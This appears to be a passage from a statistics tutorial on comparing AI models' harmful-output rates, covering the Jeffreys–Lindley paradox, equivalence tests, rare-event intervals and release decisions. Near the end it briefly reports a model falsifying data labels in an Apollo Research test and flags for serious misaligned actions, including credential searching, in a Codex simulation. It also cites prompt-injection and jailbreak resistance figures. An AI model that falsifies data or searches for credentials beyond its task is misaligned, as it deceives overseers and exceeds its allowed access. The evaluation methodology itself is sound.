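Jeffreys thought opposite decisions would be "very rare". Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, calls them an everyday occurrence in modern data sets. Who is right depends on how large the true differences tend to be.

Under the 50% prior and a significance threshold of 0.05, the tests conflict at a million responses when the absolute value of *z* is between 1.96 and 2.36. If the two rates are exactly equal, this happens in about 3% of evaluations. With a billion responses, the tests conflict in almost 5%, which is the upper limit because a test at this threshold rejects equality only 5% of the time when the rates are equal. If the rates differ and the true rate varies as the 50% prior describes, conflicts are rarer because most differences are large enough for both tests to detect. They occur in 2% of evaluations with a million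 responses and 0.25% with a billion.

Conflicts become common when true differences are small but not zero. With 100 million responses and a true excess of 0.8 per 100,000, the p-value is below 0.05 while the Bayes factor favours equality in about 46% of evaluations. Two similar models could easily differ by this amount. Jeffreys's optimism is therefore reasonable if differences are either absent or fairly large, while Lovric's warning applies if tiny differences are widespread.

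Cousins quotes the Bayesian statistician José Bernardo, who finds it hard to accept a procedure that reliably gives the wrong answer when the true value is within a few standard errors of the null. His objection applies to this example, where the Bayes factor favours equality in 74% of evaluations even though the model produces 8,000 extra harmful responses in every billion. This error may not matter for a mild harm, but it could be serious for a grave one.

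Lovric also calculates the sample size needed for a strong form of the conflict, in which the p-value is 0.05 but the null, starting from even prior odds, has a 95% posterior probability. This takes 16,816 observations if the prior's standard deviation equals that of a single observation, but such a prior is far too wide for a rare harm. The strong form needs about 67 million responses under the 50% prior and about 1.7 billion under the 10% prior. An evaluator with a realistic prior is therefore much less likely to encounter it than one would expect from Lovric's figure.

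### More data or a vaguer prior

Statisticians disagree about what the paradox is. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, define it as what happens when the prior under the alternative becomes infinitely wide. Lovric considers this a mistake and calls the effect of a widening prior "Bartlett's Anomaly". Lindley held the prior fixed and let the sample grow, and his formula contains no term for the prior's width.

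The missing width is weaker evidence than it looks. Lovric acknowledges that it is missing because Lindley left out a factor, which Bartlett restored the same year. But Lovric is still right about what Lindley meant to vary.

Robert accepts both readings and points out that they are mathematically equivalent. For a given *z*, the approximate formula depends only on the ratio τ/*SE*₀, so doubling the prior's width has the same effect as halving the standard error. With the same *z*, a Bayes factor of 14 could come from 100 million responses and the 50% prior, or from a million responses and a prior ten times as wide.

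An evaluator should respond differently, though, depending on whether the conflict comes from a wide prior or a large sample. A prior ten times as wide would treat changes of 500% as typical, which the record of past releases could show to be unreasonable. With 100 million responses, the 50% prior may be sensible and the conflict remains. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, the Bayesian Spectacles summary of Wagenmakers and Ly's work, warns against blaming the prior after the fact. Whenever the observed difference is close to zero, someone can say that the prior was too wide. If evaluators could always narrow it for that reason, no data would count in favour of the null.

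### Three scales

According to Cousins, the paradox can arise when the null hypothesis is much narrower than the standard error, and the standard error is much smaller than the width of the prior under the alternative. These conditions do not require an infinite sample. In particle physics, different facts about the world and the equipment often determine the three scales, and physicists can meet the conditions with a precise instrument even when there is no obvious sample size.

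In a safety evaluation, only the standard error depends on the number of responses. The other two scales depend on how much the developer changed the model. Suppose a developer moves a model to a new serving system and regards any change within 1% as no change. With a million responses and the 50% prior, the range regarded as no change is 1 per 100,000, the standard error is 3.2 and the prior's scale is 50, so the paradox can begin to appear.

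A point can represent this null in a Bayes factor only up to about 2.2 million responses, based on Berger and Delampady's limit of 0.47 standard errors. At that size, a p-value of 0.027 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 2. The much larger Bayes factors in the first table therefore apply only to a stricter null. An evaluator who allowed a change of just 0.1% could use a point null up to about 220 million responses.

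### Replacing the point with a narrow range

Wagenmakers and Ly show that the Bayes factor still conflicts with the p-value when the evaluator replaces the point with what they call a peri-null, a continuous prior concentrated tightly around the reference rate. But the Bayes factor, which compares the peri-null with the wider prior under the alternative, now has an upper limit.

Suppose the peri-null is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1% of the reference rate, and the alternative is the 50% prior. With the p-value still fixed at 0.027, the results are as follows.

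| Responses | BF₀₁ for the point | BF₀₁ for the peri-null |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 14 | 38 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 43 | 49 |
| No limit | No limit | 50 |

The ceiling of 50 is the ratio of the two priors' widths. With fewer than a billion responses, the data support the peri-null more than the point null, because the peri-null also allows rates such as 100.7.

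With a peri-null, however, the two results no longer contradict each other. The p-value is evidence that the rate is not exactly 100, the Bayes factor is evidence that it is within 1% of 100, and both can be true. They appear to conflict only if someone reads "statistically significant" as "different enough to need a new explanation", which is how Jeffreys used "significant".

Lovric proposes replacing the point null hypothesis with a fixed interval, and the usual significance test with an equivalence test. When the observed rate settles well inside the interval, the frequentist and Bayesian approaches both favour practical equality. They agree because both now test the interval instead of the point; the p-value against the point is unchanged.

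Wagenmakers and Ly also describe a version of the paradox that involves only Bayesian tests. One test compares a rise in the rate with a fall, and the other compares a change with no change. In the evaluation with 100 million responses, a rise is about 74 times as probable as a fall if the rate changed. Yet the same data favour no change over the 50% prior by 14 to 1. These results are consistent, because if change and no change were equally probable beforehand, the probability of a rise is only about 7% after seeing the data. A developer who read only the first result would probably think the new model was worse.

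### Recovering the size of the difference

Spanos defends significance tests using the particle-collision experiment, in which 106,298 of 527,135 collisions (20.165%) were of the predicted type, against a theoretical share of 20%. The p-value is 0.0027, while the Bayes factor under a uniform prior is 8 in favour of exactly 20%. Spanos then adds a severity assessment to find how large a difference the significant result supports.

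The severity of the claim that a rate exceeds some value is the probability of observing a lower rate than the one actually observed if the true rate equaled that value. Spanos asks for a severity of 0.9. The strongest claim that meets this threshold in the collision data is that the share exceeds 20.095%. A physicist must then decide whether an excess of 0.095 percentage points matters.

For the five evaluations with a p-value of 0.027, the method supports an excess of more than 9 per 100,000 in the smallest sample, 2.9 at a million responses, 0.3 at 100 million and 0.09 at a billion. These figures show that the five results are not equally alarming. In a simple case like this one, they are the lower limits of one-sided 90% confidence intervals, so an evaluator could report the intervals without using the term "severity".

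Robert objects that the user has to choose both the severity threshold and the size of difference that matters, and that neither choice comes from the theory. Any safety decision requires the second choice, whatever method the evaluator uses, so that part of the objection is weak here. His stronger objection is that Spanos turns a two-sided test into a one-sided assessment after seeing the direction of the observed difference.

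Spanos also criticises the Bayes factor because, in the collision data, it is 8 for exactly 20% but 722 for exactly 20.165%. Robert replies that nobody had proposed 20.165% before the experiment, so its good fit is no argument against the theoretical value. A Bayes factor in favour of equality is often misread as showing that the reference rate fits the data best. But in the evaluation with 100 million responses, a rate of 100.7 fits more than 11 times as well as 100. The Bayes factor still favours the null only because the prior spreads the alternative over many rates that fit far worse.

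*Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (2019) argues that a Bayes factor comparing a point hypothesis with a vague alternative is a poor measure of support for the point hypothesis by itself, and becomes less useful as the sample grows. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing the estimated rate and its interval alongside the Bayes factor.

Wijayatunga attributes the paradox to measuring distance in standard errors. When the standard error is tiny, a trivial difference can equal several standard errors. In the extrasensory perception experiment, the standard error was 0.000049 and the 99% confidence interval ran from 0.50005 to 0.50030. Wijayatunga asks what purpose a test serves when the estimate is so precise, and suggests treating any value from 0.4995 to 0.5005 as one half.

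The proposed rule is to accept the null whenever the confidence interval overlaps the acceptable range, even if the p-value is small enough to reject it. This is reasonable for a huge sample but dangerous for a small one. If a model gives 17 harmful responses in 10,000, the exact 95% interval for its rate is about 99 to 272 per 100,000. This overlaps an acceptable range of 95 to 105 per 100,000, so the model would pass even though its observed rate is 70% above the reference.

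Wijayatunga and Spanos both make a further argument that does not work for a real evaluation, because an evaluator has only one finite sample. They argue that if *z* stayed fixed while the sample grew forever, the observed rate would converge on the reference rate, so the null would have to be true and rejecting it would be a false alarm. With 100 million responses, a *z* of 2.21 could come from a true rate of 100 or of 100.7.

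### Jeffreys's warning about correlated data

Cousins recalls Jeffreys's advice that when the two tests disagree in a large sample, "internal correlation should be suspected and tested". If the responses are clustered and the evaluator ignores the clustering, an ordinary fluctuation can look like a small but significant departure from the null.

In the invented data set, a slight correlation between responses to the same prompt would end the disagreement. The p-value rises above 0.05 if the true variance is 28% larger than the formula for independent responses gives. With ten responses to each prompt, a correlation of 0.03 is enough to increase the variance by that much.

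An evaluator should therefore recalculate the standard error, clustering outputs by prompt and perhaps by user or topic, before trying other ways to resolve the disagreement. Any further data should come from new prompts.

### Lowering the significance level as the sample grows

Replacing 0.05 with a single stricter threshold doesn't prevent the disagreement at every sample size. Some researchers have proposed a threshold of 0.005 for new discoveries. Under the 50% prior, a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1 when the sample size is about 10 million. In a larger sample, the Bayes factor favours equality even when the p-value is just below 0.005.

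The p-value threshold has to keep falling as the sample grows. The statistician I. J. Good suggested multiplying the p-value by the square root of *n*/100, which standardises every result to a sample of 100, and then comparing it with a fixed level. The table compares the p-value thresholds his rule gives at a level of 0.05 with the p-values at which the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

| Responses | BF₀₁ = 1, 50% prior | BF₀₁ = 1, 10% prior | Good's rule, counting responses | Good's rule, counting expected harmful responses |
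|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.066 | 0.24 | 0.0016 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0.016 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0051 | 0.031 | 0.00016 | 0.005 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0085 | 0.00005 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.000016 | 0.0005 |

Good's rule is far too strict for rare harms if *n* is the number of responses, because 100 responses at a harm rate of 0.1% are nearly useless as a standard. If *n* is instead the expected number of harmful responses, the rule gives almost the same thresholds as the 50% prior. Evaluators who find that prior reasonable can use this version as a shortcut, but they still have to choose a prior. The 10% prior gives thresholds about five or six times as high in the larger samples.

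Michael Naaman proposed a stricter rule in 2016, in which the significance level falls faster than 1/*n*. An analyst who kept testing as the sample grew would then make only a finite number of errors. For a million responses, the significance level would be below one in a million, and the observed rate would have to exceed the reference rate by more than 15 per 100,000 to be significant.

Wagenmakers and Ly give a frequentist reason for lowering the significance level. The usual practice fixes the false-alarm rate and uses a larger sample only to detect smaller differences. Someone who instead minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and missed differences will use some of the extra data to reduce false alarms, so the significance level falls as the sample grows. Jeffreys's tests behave similarly.

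Robert objects that Fisher's approach gives no principle for choosing how quickly the significance level should fall as the sample grows. Spanos adds that any rule based on sample size will be crude because a test's power also depends on other things, which in this example include the rarity of the harm. Lowering the level also reduces power. With 100 million responses and a true excess of 0.8 per 100,000, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0015 cuts the chance of detecting the excess from 72% to 26%. The evaluator would have to decide whether avoiding false alarms is worth missing such an excess, and should weigh the two errors according to the harm involved.

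### Priors that are indifferent to sample size

The repair can also start from the Bayesian side. Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, looks for a prior under which the Bayes factor depends only on *z*, like the p-value. For a difference *d* from the reference rate, the answer is

$$\pi(d) = \frac{c}{|d|}$$

where *c* is a constant. This prior gives equal weight to each tenfold range of differences: from 0.1 to 1 per 100,000, from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100, and so on in both directions. A larger sample moves the observed difference into a lower range, which the prior treats in the same way as the last one. But the ranges never end, so their total weight is infinite and the formula isn't a genuine probability distribution.

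Fowlie's workable version cuts the prior off at a smallest and a largest difference. If an evaluator allows differences between 0.1 and 100 per 100,000 in either direction, the Bayes factor at a fixed p-value of 0.027 is 0.66 with a million responses, 0.86 with 100 million and 1.1 with a billion. Under the 50% prior, it rises from 1.4 to 43 over the same range. At 10 billion responses, the observed excess of 0.07 per 100,000 is smaller than any difference the prior allows, and the paradox returns, with a Bayes factor of about 10.

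Most safety evaluations would end before this delay does, but the Bayes factor would support equality much less strongly. If the observed rate matched the reference rate exactly, the evidence for equality would be only 2 to 1 with a million responses and about 6 to 1 with 100 million, compared with 16 to 1 and 158 to 1 under the 50% prior. The truncated prior also gives a one-third probability to changes of less than 1% of the reference rate. That may be reasonable when comparing two minor versions of the same model, but it would be strange to give such small changes that much probability after a faulty migration that drops the safety instructions.

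## Reporting the size of the difference and testing it against a margin

A stricter significance level or a more realistic prior can change the conclusion about exact equality, but neither measures how many more harmful outputs the new model would produce. To measure that, the evaluator needs an estimate of the difference and an interval around it. The evaluator can then assess whether the difference is tolerable by testing it against the margin, the smallest difference that would matter.

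### The same excess in different units

The new model's observed rate is 7 per 100,000 above the reference rate. The interval for the true excess uses the standard error at the observed rate, 3.27 per 100,000:

$$7 \pm 1.96 \times 3.27 = 0.6 \text{ to } 13.4 \text{ per 100,000}$$

The evaluator can convert this interval into other units by simple arithmetic. The last row of the table assumes a billion responses a day, which is hypothetical but realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models receive billions of queries every day.

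| Form | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safe responses | 99.893%, against 99.900% | 99.887% to 99.899% |
| Rate difference, per 100,000 | 7 | 0.6 to 13.4 |
| Rate ratio | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.13 |
| Responses for each extra harmful output | about 14,000 | 7,500 to 170,000 |
| Extra harmful outputs a day | 70,000 | 6,000 to 134,000 |

Most readers would see nothing to worry about if a developer announced that the share of safe responses had slipped from 99.900% to 99.893%, but they would be alarmed if a journalist wrote that the new model will produce 70,000 more harmful outputs every day. Both statements are accurate. The evaluator can make selective quotation harder by publishing the difference, the ratio and the daily count together. The evaluator also needs to give the baseline for the count, which is a million harmful outputs a day at the reference rate.

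The interval matters most for the daily count. The data are compatible with anything from 6,000 to 134,000, so reporting only 70,000 would make the estimate look more precise than it is.

Rate ratios are convenient for comparing harms of very different frequency, but they can make a small absolute change look very large. In the production figures from Williams and colleagues, extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. This 46-fold rise adds fewer harmful outputs than the 7% rise in the invented data.

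A ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In relative terms, the success rate rose by less than 4%, while the failure rate fell by 94%. The failure rate is more useful for safety decisions because harm comes from the failures.

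Prediction errors for rare harms are also easier to interpret as ratios. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, and the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Such predictions can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but they are too imprecise to detect a 7% rise in the rate.

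### Why Cohen's h misleads for rare harms

Researchers often look for a standard effect size with ready-made labels. For two proportions, the usual choice is Cohen's *h*:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

Jacob Cohen suggested calling an *h* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the invented data, *h* is 0.002, a hundredth of "small". If the harm rate doubled to 200 per 100,000, *h* would still be only 0.026. The rate would have to rise 17-fold, to about 1,720 per 100,000, before *h* reached 0.2. Eliminating the harm altogether would give an *h* of 0.063, also below 0.2.

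Cohen designed *h* for planning sample sizes. Differences with the same *h* are about equally easy to detect with the same number of responses, whatever the starting rate. Multiplying *h* by the square root of the sample size approximates the *z* of a significance test. In the example, 0.00218 × 1,000 is 2.18, close to the actual value of 2.21.

How easy a difference is to detect has little to do with how dangerous it is. A rise from 50% to 50.11% has the same *h* as the rise in the example but adds 109 harmful outputs per 100,000 responses instead of the example's 7. So a report of "a negligible effect (*h* = 0.002)" means only that the difference is hard to detect in a small sample. Labels such as "negligible" come from behavioural research, where researchers don't multiply the effect by a billion responses a day.

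### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and requires evidence to the contrary. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. With a margin of δ on either side of the reference rate, the null hypotheses are

$$p \le p_0 - \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \ge p_0 + \delta$$

and the evaluator calculates how far the observed rate is from each edge:

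$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\hat p - (p_0 - \delta)}{SE}, \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\hat p - (p_0 + \delta)}{SE}$$

The evaluator may conclude that the rates are equivalent only after rejecting both null hypotheses, each at the 5% level. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because a rate can't be too low and too high at once.

Suppose the margin is 20% of the reference rate, so its edges are 80 and 120 per 100,000. The observed rate is 8.3 standard errors above the lower edge and 4.0 below the upper one. The larger p-value is about 0.00003, so the evaluator can claim equivalence within this margin. With a margin of 10%, the upper edge is 110. The observed rate is 0.9 standard errors below it and the p-value is 0.18, so the evaluator can't claim equivalence.

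A quicker way to run both tests is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Here it is

$$107 \pm 1.645 \times 3.27 = 101.6 \text{ to } 112.4 \text{ per 100,000}$$

which fits between 80 and 120 but not between 90 and 110. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in a single tail.

So the rate in the invented data is significantly different from the reference rate (p = 0.027) and, with the wider margin, equivalent to it. Both results can hold because a rate can differ from 100 and still be well below 120. The next table shows all four combinations of the two test results with the 20% margin.

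| Harmful responses | Observed rate, per 100,000 | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 94.8 to 105.2 | No | Yes |
| 1,070 in 1,000,000 | 107 | 101.6 to 112.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,300 in 1,000,000 | 130 | 124.1 to 135.9 | Yes | No |
| 10 in 10,000 | 100 | 54 to 170 | No | No |

In the bottom row, the observed rate matches the reference rate exactly, but the true rate could easily be 50% higher.

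More data can strengthen the evidence both that the rates differ and that the difference is within the margin. If the observed rate stayed at 107 per 100,000 over 10 million responses, the p-value against exact equality would be about 3 × 10⁻¹². The 90% interval would shrink to between 105.3 and 108.7 per 100,000, and the rates would be equivalent even with the 10% margin.

The observed excess is 7%, but the sample is too small to rule out 10%, so failing the test at 10% doesn't mean that the excess is larger than 10%. To show that, the evaluator would need an interval entirely above 110.

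A large fall in the harm rate is no reason to reject a model for release, so an evaluator making that decision can use a non-inferiority test. This test keeps only the null hypothesis that the harm rate is at or above the upper edge of the margin. The invented data pass it with a margin of 20% and fail it with a margin of 10%, as they do in the equivalence test. The two tests give different results when a model improves a lot. In OpenAI's Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is non-inferior to Sol but not equivalent.

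As with a significance test, the standard error has to reflect how the evaluator collected the data. In the clustered cases below, each prompt has ten responses with a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, as before.

| How the evaluator collected the data | 90% interval for the excess, per 100,000 | Smallest margin that the data pass, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses, fixed reference rate | 1.6 to 12.4 | 12.4 |
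| Independent responses, reference rate estimated from another million | −0.5 to 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Ten responses per prompt, fixed reference rate | −3.3 to 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Ten responses per prompt, reference rate estimated in the same way | −7.4 to 21.4 | 21.4 |

Poor data made equality harder to reject in the significance test, so a developer who relies on "no significant difference" benefits from collecting less data. In the equivalence test, poor data make it harder for a model to pass, and in the bottom row the model fails even at a margin of 20 per 100,000. A developer who wants to pass a model therefore has a reason to collect more data.

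The evaluator can also calculate beforehand how likely a model is to pass if its true rate is within the margin. With a million independent responses and a margin of 10%, a model whose true rate equals the reference rate passes the equivalence test about 87% of the time. A model whose true rate is 5% above the reference rate passes only 46% of the time, even though it is also within the margin. An evaluator who expects a small rise therefore needs a much larger sample to show that it is tolerable than one who expects no rise.

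### The probability of exceeding the margin

A Bayesian analyst can skip the sharp null by using a continuous prior over the possible harm rates, with no probability reserved for exact equality. The analyst then updates the prior with the data and calculates the posterior probability that the harm rate lies beyond the margin.

With a broad prior, the updated distribution for the invented data is close to a normal curve centred on 107 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 3.27. The probability that the true rate is above the reference rate is about 98%. The probability that it exceeds the reference by more than 10% is

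$$P(p > 110 \mid \text{data}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{110-107}{3.27}\right) \approx 0.18$$

and the probability that it exceeds the reference by more than 20% is about 0.00003. These match the p-values of the tests at the upper edge. With a broad prior and plenty of data, the frequentist and Bayesian calculations almost coincide, so the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox doesn't arise.

The prior matters far less here than for the Bayes factor. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 50% of the reference rate also gives 18%, and the 10% prior gives about 12%. Even the uniform prior from 0 to 1, which led to a Bayes factor of 1,110 in favour of equality, gives about 19%.

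This approach suits a retrained model, for which exact equality isn't credible, but it can badly overstate the risk after a migration to a new serving system. If the developer starts with a 95% probability that the migration changes nothing, and uses the 50% prior for faulty migrations, the probability that the model's rate exceeds the reference by more than 10% is below 1%.

### Release or delay

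A probability of 18% doesn't settle whether to release the model, because the decision also depends on what each mistake would cost. Suppose again that a month's delay costs $2 million and that the model gives a billion responses a month. The rule it sometimes breaks is now one against bad financial advice, and each harmful response costs $25 on average. A release is worthwhile if its expected cost is below $2 million. Using the broad prior, that cost is

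$$N \times c \times E(p - p_0 \mid \text{data}) = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \$25 \times 0.00007 = \$1.75 \text{ million}$$

The developer should release the model, but only just. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Expected cost of release | Cost of delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.75 million | $2 million | Release |
| A harmful response costs $35 | $2.45 million | $2 million | Delay |
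| The model gives 1.5 billion responses a month | $2.63 million | $2 million | Delay |
| A month's delay costs $1.5 million | $1.75 million | $1.5 million | Delay |
| After a release, the fix takes two months instead of one | $3.5 million | $2 million | Delay |
| The evaluator uses the 10% prior | $1.6 million | $2 million | Release |
| A regulator fines the developer $5 million if the true excess is above 10 per 100,000 | $2.65 million | $2 million | Delay |
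| Exact equality has a prior probability of 95% | about $0.06 million | $2 million | Release |

In the table, moderate changes to the costs, the traffic or the time to a fix reverse the decision. The decision depends little on the width of the prior but heavily on the probability of exact equality. An evaluator should therefore put more effort into finding out what a harmful response costs, and whether the change to the model could plausibly have had any effect, than into choosing between a prior width of 10% and one of 50%.

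The expected cost doesn't depend on the p-value. Ten times as many responses at the same observed rate would make the p-value much smaller but leave the expected cost at $1.75 million. When cost rises in proportion to harm, only the average expected excess matters. The 18% probability matters when the cost jumps at a threshold, as it does with the fine, which adds 18% of $5 million, or $0.9 million, to the expected cost.

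The developer can use the same calculation to decide whether to collect more responses. There is about a 38% chance that the true excess is above the break-even value of 8 per 100,000, which would make releasing the model a mistake. That mistake would cost about $570,000 on average, so the developer should pay at most about $216,000 (38% of the average loss) to know the harm rate exactly. A further 10 million responses would be worth considerably less than that if the developer could act on them only after the release.

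### Are margins arbitrary?

The verdict on the invented data depends on whether the margin is 10% or 20%, and the counts provide no basis for choosing between them. Robert objected to Spanos's severity assessments on the same grounds. The criticism is fair when an evaluator adopts a margin out of habit, for example by choosing 20% because it is a round number or because another team used it.

Omitting the margin doesn't make the verdict any less arbitrary, though. A significance test at the 5% level also has a smallest observed excess that it will flag, and this depends on the sample size, so the evaluation budget in effect sets the tolerance. At the example's reference rate, the smallest excess flagged is about 20 per 100,000 with 100,000 responses, 6.2 with a million and 0.62 with 100 million. A margin derived from costs is open to dispute, but critics can at least see the costs and argue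 about them.

The evaluator can also publish the smallest margin at which the model would pass, which is 12.4 per 100,000 for a million independent responses and a fixed reference rate. A reader who would tolerate 15 can accept the model, and one who would tolerate only 10 can ask for more evidence. The official verdict should still use the margin set in the plan.

### Intervals when harmful outputs are very rare

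The intervals so far use the normal approximation, which works well with 1,070 harmful responses. It gives a 95% interval of 100.6 to 113.4 per 100,000, and an exact calculation gives nearly the same interval, about 100.7 to 113.6. The approximation is inaccurate when there are only a few harmful responses. With none, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true rate is known to be exactly zero.

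The standard remedy is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses binomial probabilities directly. For *k* harmful responses among *n* and a 95% interval (α = 0.05), its limits are the rates that solve

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{low}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{low}})^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_{\text{high}}^{\,i}(1-p_{\text{high}})^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. If *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero. The table shows both kinds of interval for 100,000 responses.

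| Harmful responses in 100,000 | Normal 95% interval, per 100,000 | Clopper–Pearson 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

When there are no harmful responses, only the upper limit is in question, so many people use a one-sided 95% limit. It is the rate at which a sample of *n* would contain no harmful response 5% of the time:

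$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if 100,000 responses include no harmful one, the true rate could still be about 3 per 100,000. At a billion responses a day, that would be about 30,000 harmful outputs. Sheahan and Carroll make the equivalent point that a true rate of roughly 0.003% gives a 95% chance of at least one event in 100,000 samples.

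OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified labels. By the rule of three, its true rate with the explanation could still be as high as 15 per 100,000. Comparing the two sets of runs is much more conclusive than the zero alone, because if the explanation had no effect, the chance that all 17 falsifications would fall in the smaller set is less than one in 100 million.

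Showing that a very rare harm has not become more common takes many responses. To put the upper limit at 0.1 per 100,000, the rate of extremist content with GPT-5, an evaluator would need 3 million responses with no failures. A new model with exactly that rate would produce no failures in that many responses only 5% of the time.

### Estimating harms too rare to count

Two methods from 2026 estimate the probability of a harmful response to one particular prompt. Both need fewer responses because they make the model fail more often and then correct the estimate for the increase.

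Angell and colleagues first show how much ordinary testing can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. The figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%.

Their method is importance sampling. The researchers add a vector to the model's internal activations that makes harmful replies more likely, and they collect replies from this "steered" model. They then weight each harmful reply by how probable it is under the original model compared with the steered one:

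$$\hat q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{steered}}(x_i)}$$

Here *m* is the number of replies, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the judge labels reply *x*ᵢ harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the steered model's 500 replies are harmful, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times less probable under the original model than under the steered one. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

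The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The formula is correct on average, but an estimate from a finite sample can still be wrong. If the original model has a way of failing that the steered model rarely shows, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have.

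Even a perfect estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They therefore use estimates for many requests and extreme value statistics to predict the average and worst-case risk for requests they haven't tested.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of any opening of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Their algorithm searches for openings that a classifier labels harmful, counts every continuation of them as harmful, and adds up their probabilities.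 Because the search's only possible error is to miss harmful replies, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

If the classifier's labels are right, this bound is certain to hold, whereas a Clopper–Pearson limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the bound were above a fixed limit, it would prove that the model exceeds that limit on the prompt. It can't show that a model is safe enough, because a non-inferiority test requires an upper bound on the harm rate.

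### How system cards report the size of a change

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. For its simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks, it reports the rates, the counts and a 53% reduction in serious flags. If we treat the tasks as independent and ignore the pairing, the counts give a 95% interval for the reduction of about 30% to 69%. This is good evidence that the rate fell substantially, but it doesn't establish that the rate halved.

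OpenAI also reports that milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. The table compares these results with the invented data and with a result from Anthropic's older *Claude 4.1 System Card*. That card reports harmless response rates of 98.76% (± 0.29%) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% (± 0.43%) for Claude Opus 4 on requests that break Anthropic's rules. The intervals assume that Anthropic's ± values are 95% limits.

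| Comparison | Change in harm rate, per 100,000 | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Cohen's *h*, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented data, new model against reference rate | +7 | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.13) | 0.002 |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, serious flags | −72 | 0.47 (0.31 to 0.70) | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, milder flags | −5,840 | 0.70 (0.68 to 0.72) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 against Claude Opus 4, harmful responses | −1,490 | 0.45 (0.34 to 0.60) | 0.11 |

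Every *h* in the table is below Cohen's threshold for a small effect, even in the two comparisons where harmful behaviour fell by more than half. Anthropic called its result "slight improvements", which is understandable for a rise in harmless responses from 97.27% to 98.76%, but the share of harmful responses fell by 55%.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports differences in words rather than numbers. It describes the new model's share of harmless replies to single requests as "slightly lower" than that of Claude Opus 5, and attributes most of the decline to questions about illegal substances. The new model's results on election integrity were also lower, but "within the margin of error". A margin of error is half the width of an interval and reflects only the size of the sample, whereas the margin of an equivalence test reflects how much harm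 people are willing to tolerate. A small test set has a wide margin of error, so even a serious decline can fall within it.

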